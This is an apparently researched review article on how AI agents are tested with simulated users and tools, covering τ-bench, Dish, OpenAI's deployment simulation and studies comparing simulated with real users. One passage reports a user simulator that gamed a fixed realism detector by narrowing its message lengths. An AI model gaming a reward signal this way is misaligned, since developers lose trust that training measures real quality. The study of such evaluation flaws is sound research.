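Simulating less of a test can make it more realistic. Dish, an addition to Petri from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, runs the agent inside software that people use, such as Claude Code. The agent gets its real instructions and tool definitions, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' responses. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding audits, using Dish raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

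In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, in tests with GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether errors would become more or less common.

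OpenAI also applied the method to coding agents, with a language model simulating the tools. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time of that run, and a database of earlier calls and responses. This information raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, so the judge could do little better than guess.

Past conversations mostly contain work that people already give to agents, so testers still have to invent situations to find out what an agent would do in a rare emergency or with a tool nobody has yet trusted it to use.

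## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users behave only partly like real ones. When researchers compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks, most simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people. In a second study, the simulator instead made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. Simulated users remain a cheap way to compare agents, and several groups are trying to make them more lifelike.

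### Requests written from the documentation

ToolAlpaca's requests fit its tools closely because ChatGPT was shown each tool's function list when it wrote them. Tang and colleagues asked for "realistic scenarios" but banned vague phrases such as "a specific xxx", so a request usually contains the values the function needs.

The request for Japan's holidays next year, for example, states the country and the year. A person with the same need might ask whether the Tokyo office will be open on Monday. The assistant would then have to work out the country and the date, and realize that a list of public holidays could help.

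If the assistant asked for a missing detail, ChatGPT, playing the user, could make one up, because it had no goal or personal details to draw on, only the conversation so far. Nothing in the prompt allowed for a user who didn't know the answer.

The same framework produced the tasks for ToolAlpaca's other test, which replaced the simulated tools with real APIs. The requests were still written from documentation, so the test provides little evidence of how the models would handle vaguer requests.

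### A customer with a hidden goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents that used tools implemented in code and talked with a user simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 received a customer's identity, wishes and preferences, which the agent could not see, and revealed them over several turns. It saw the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ended the conversation with a stop signal.

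In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent has to learn this preference, compare the savings of $54.04 and $41.64, and process the return.

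A program compares the final database with a single correct outcome, so the hidden instruction has to specify every choice that could affect that outcome. This makes the grading objective, but it also gives every simulated customer a full set of preferences from the start, whereas real customers sometimes make up their minds during the conversation.

GPT-4 words its messages differently each time, so researchers can repeat a task to see how consistent an agent is. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimated chance that it would succeed k times out of k is

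C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its estimated chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was below 25%. The simulated user cost $0.23 per task. With people, eight rounds of the 115 shop tasks would take 920 conversations.

Yao and colleagues knew that the simulated user had weaknesses. In one conversation, it didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation. They replied that real users also vary in skill and that agents should cope with this. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that simulated users make the same mistakes as real ones.

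### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US residents to play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

For each behaviour, they scored a simulator's similarity to people as

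100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Equal rates would give 100.

Zhou and colleagues averaged these scores within four areas: style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. Two more scores covered the agent's success rate and the ratings it received. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. A more capable model was not necessarily a better simulator. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1.

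| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

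Simulated users also gave more of their information early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, compared with 32% for people. Part of this difference could be because the simulator's conversations were shorter.

In a task about returning an air purifier, the person writes "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answers "I am not sure" when the agent asks which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, writes full, friendly sentences and finishes in three turns, while the person takes eight. The customer's manner doesn't explain the whole difference, since both gave the same name and postcode but only the person's attempt led to an authentication error.

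Zhou and colleagues report that simulated users generally used less accusatory language than people. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, for example, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologized and asked for help finding the right one. Their evidence on objections is the weakest part of the comparison, because a program counted words such as "useless" and "instead" in every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. GPT-4o also changed its approach more than twice as often as people did, but GPT-5-mini did so less often than people on the 50-task subset.

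### Agent success and ratings

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It scored lower with four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

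To measure how much the choice of simulator mattered, they sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |s_b − h_b|,

where n_b of the N tasks are at level b, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates there with simulated users and with people. This average gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The groups of people also differed from one another by about 8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore predicted the agent's success about as well as another group of people would have, even though its User-Sim Index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest. A simulator can get the success rates roughly right without behaving much like a person.

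Models were also poor substitutes for human raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and the likelihood of using it again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, judging the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Some of those outcomes may have been acceptable alternatives that the check didn't allow for. In other cases, the person may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong thing.

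Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. In their view, success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Agreement among several simulators makes a result less dependent on one model, but a claim about real users needs a test with people.

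Their human baseline has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out someone else's request, and they could see some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which τ-bench's simulated users can't see. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 rated the participant's role-playing as good enough, which may have removed some of the confusion and impatience that real customers show.

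### A second study, in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, confirmed some of these differences with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. Simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their turns and asked questions in 18.8%, about twice the human rates of 19.9% and 9.8%. But they took about as many turns as the human users and used about as many words per turn, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found simulators too wordy.

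The effect on success was also less one-sided. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

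Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks could come from how the researchers selected them, since a task can fail five times by bad luck. If every success rate had been equally likely beforehand, a task that failed five times would on average succeed in about 14% of new runs. The 30.8% is well above that, but it comes from only three tasks.

Changing the model that played the user also changed the agent's score. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer comparing two agents' published scores could mistake a difference this large for a difference between the agents. Each figure averages only three runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

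The agent's success rate with human users depended on who took part. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A simulator tuned to match the average user could still give the wrong success rate for both groups.

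Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, they blamed the user alone, for example for misunderstanding something or following the instructions only partly. Real customers can be unclear too, but they don't have to remember a shopping problem that was assigned to them. Part of the "easy mode" may therefore come from language models following an assigned role more carefully than paid participants do.

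### Making simulators more like people

Telling a model to act more naturally doesn't reliably make it behave more like a real user. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its User-Sim Index, which measures similarity to real users, fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in agent success between simulated and real users grew from 18 points to 29.

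*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the search for better simulator instructions. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personalities for the simulated user, and the search favours versions whose conversations resemble human ones and cover a wide range of behaviour. For the customer-service tasks, the human conversations were the 495 that Zhou and colleagues had collected. In a blind test, annotators judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the ordinary simulator. Agents trained with these users also did better with live people, with a reported 23% gain in task success. The result with live people is more useful evidence than the blind test, because a simulated user can sound human and still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform.

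*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, UserLM-2.0, trained on real chatbot conversations and then rewarded for conveying the user's whole task and for writing text that a detector classified as real. A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. The rate was 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model prompted to act as a user.

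Gul and colleagues had to retrain the detector every 25 steps. When the detector was fixed, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it, and ended up sounding less natural than one trained with no reward for naturalness. They also trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, without tools. In a τ-bench task, a user who conveyed 80% of the details could still leave out the one that determines the correct outcome.

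*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to reproduce 13 awkward behaviours in customer-support conversations, including leaving preferences unstated, changing requirements and answering clarifying questions unhelpfully. ToolAlpaca's prompts discouraged most of these.

Researchers also need a way to tell whether a new simulator is better. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favouring one agent or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six. One set came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulated and real users in maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou's team designed its own measures, which detected all ten faults, but it had also designed the faults.

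They then compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps and documents. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked the agents most accurately, but another behaved more like the real users. The measures of behaviour could also be misleading. The ordinary simulator talked for longer than real users, so its conversations looked more human when the researchers made it stop too early.
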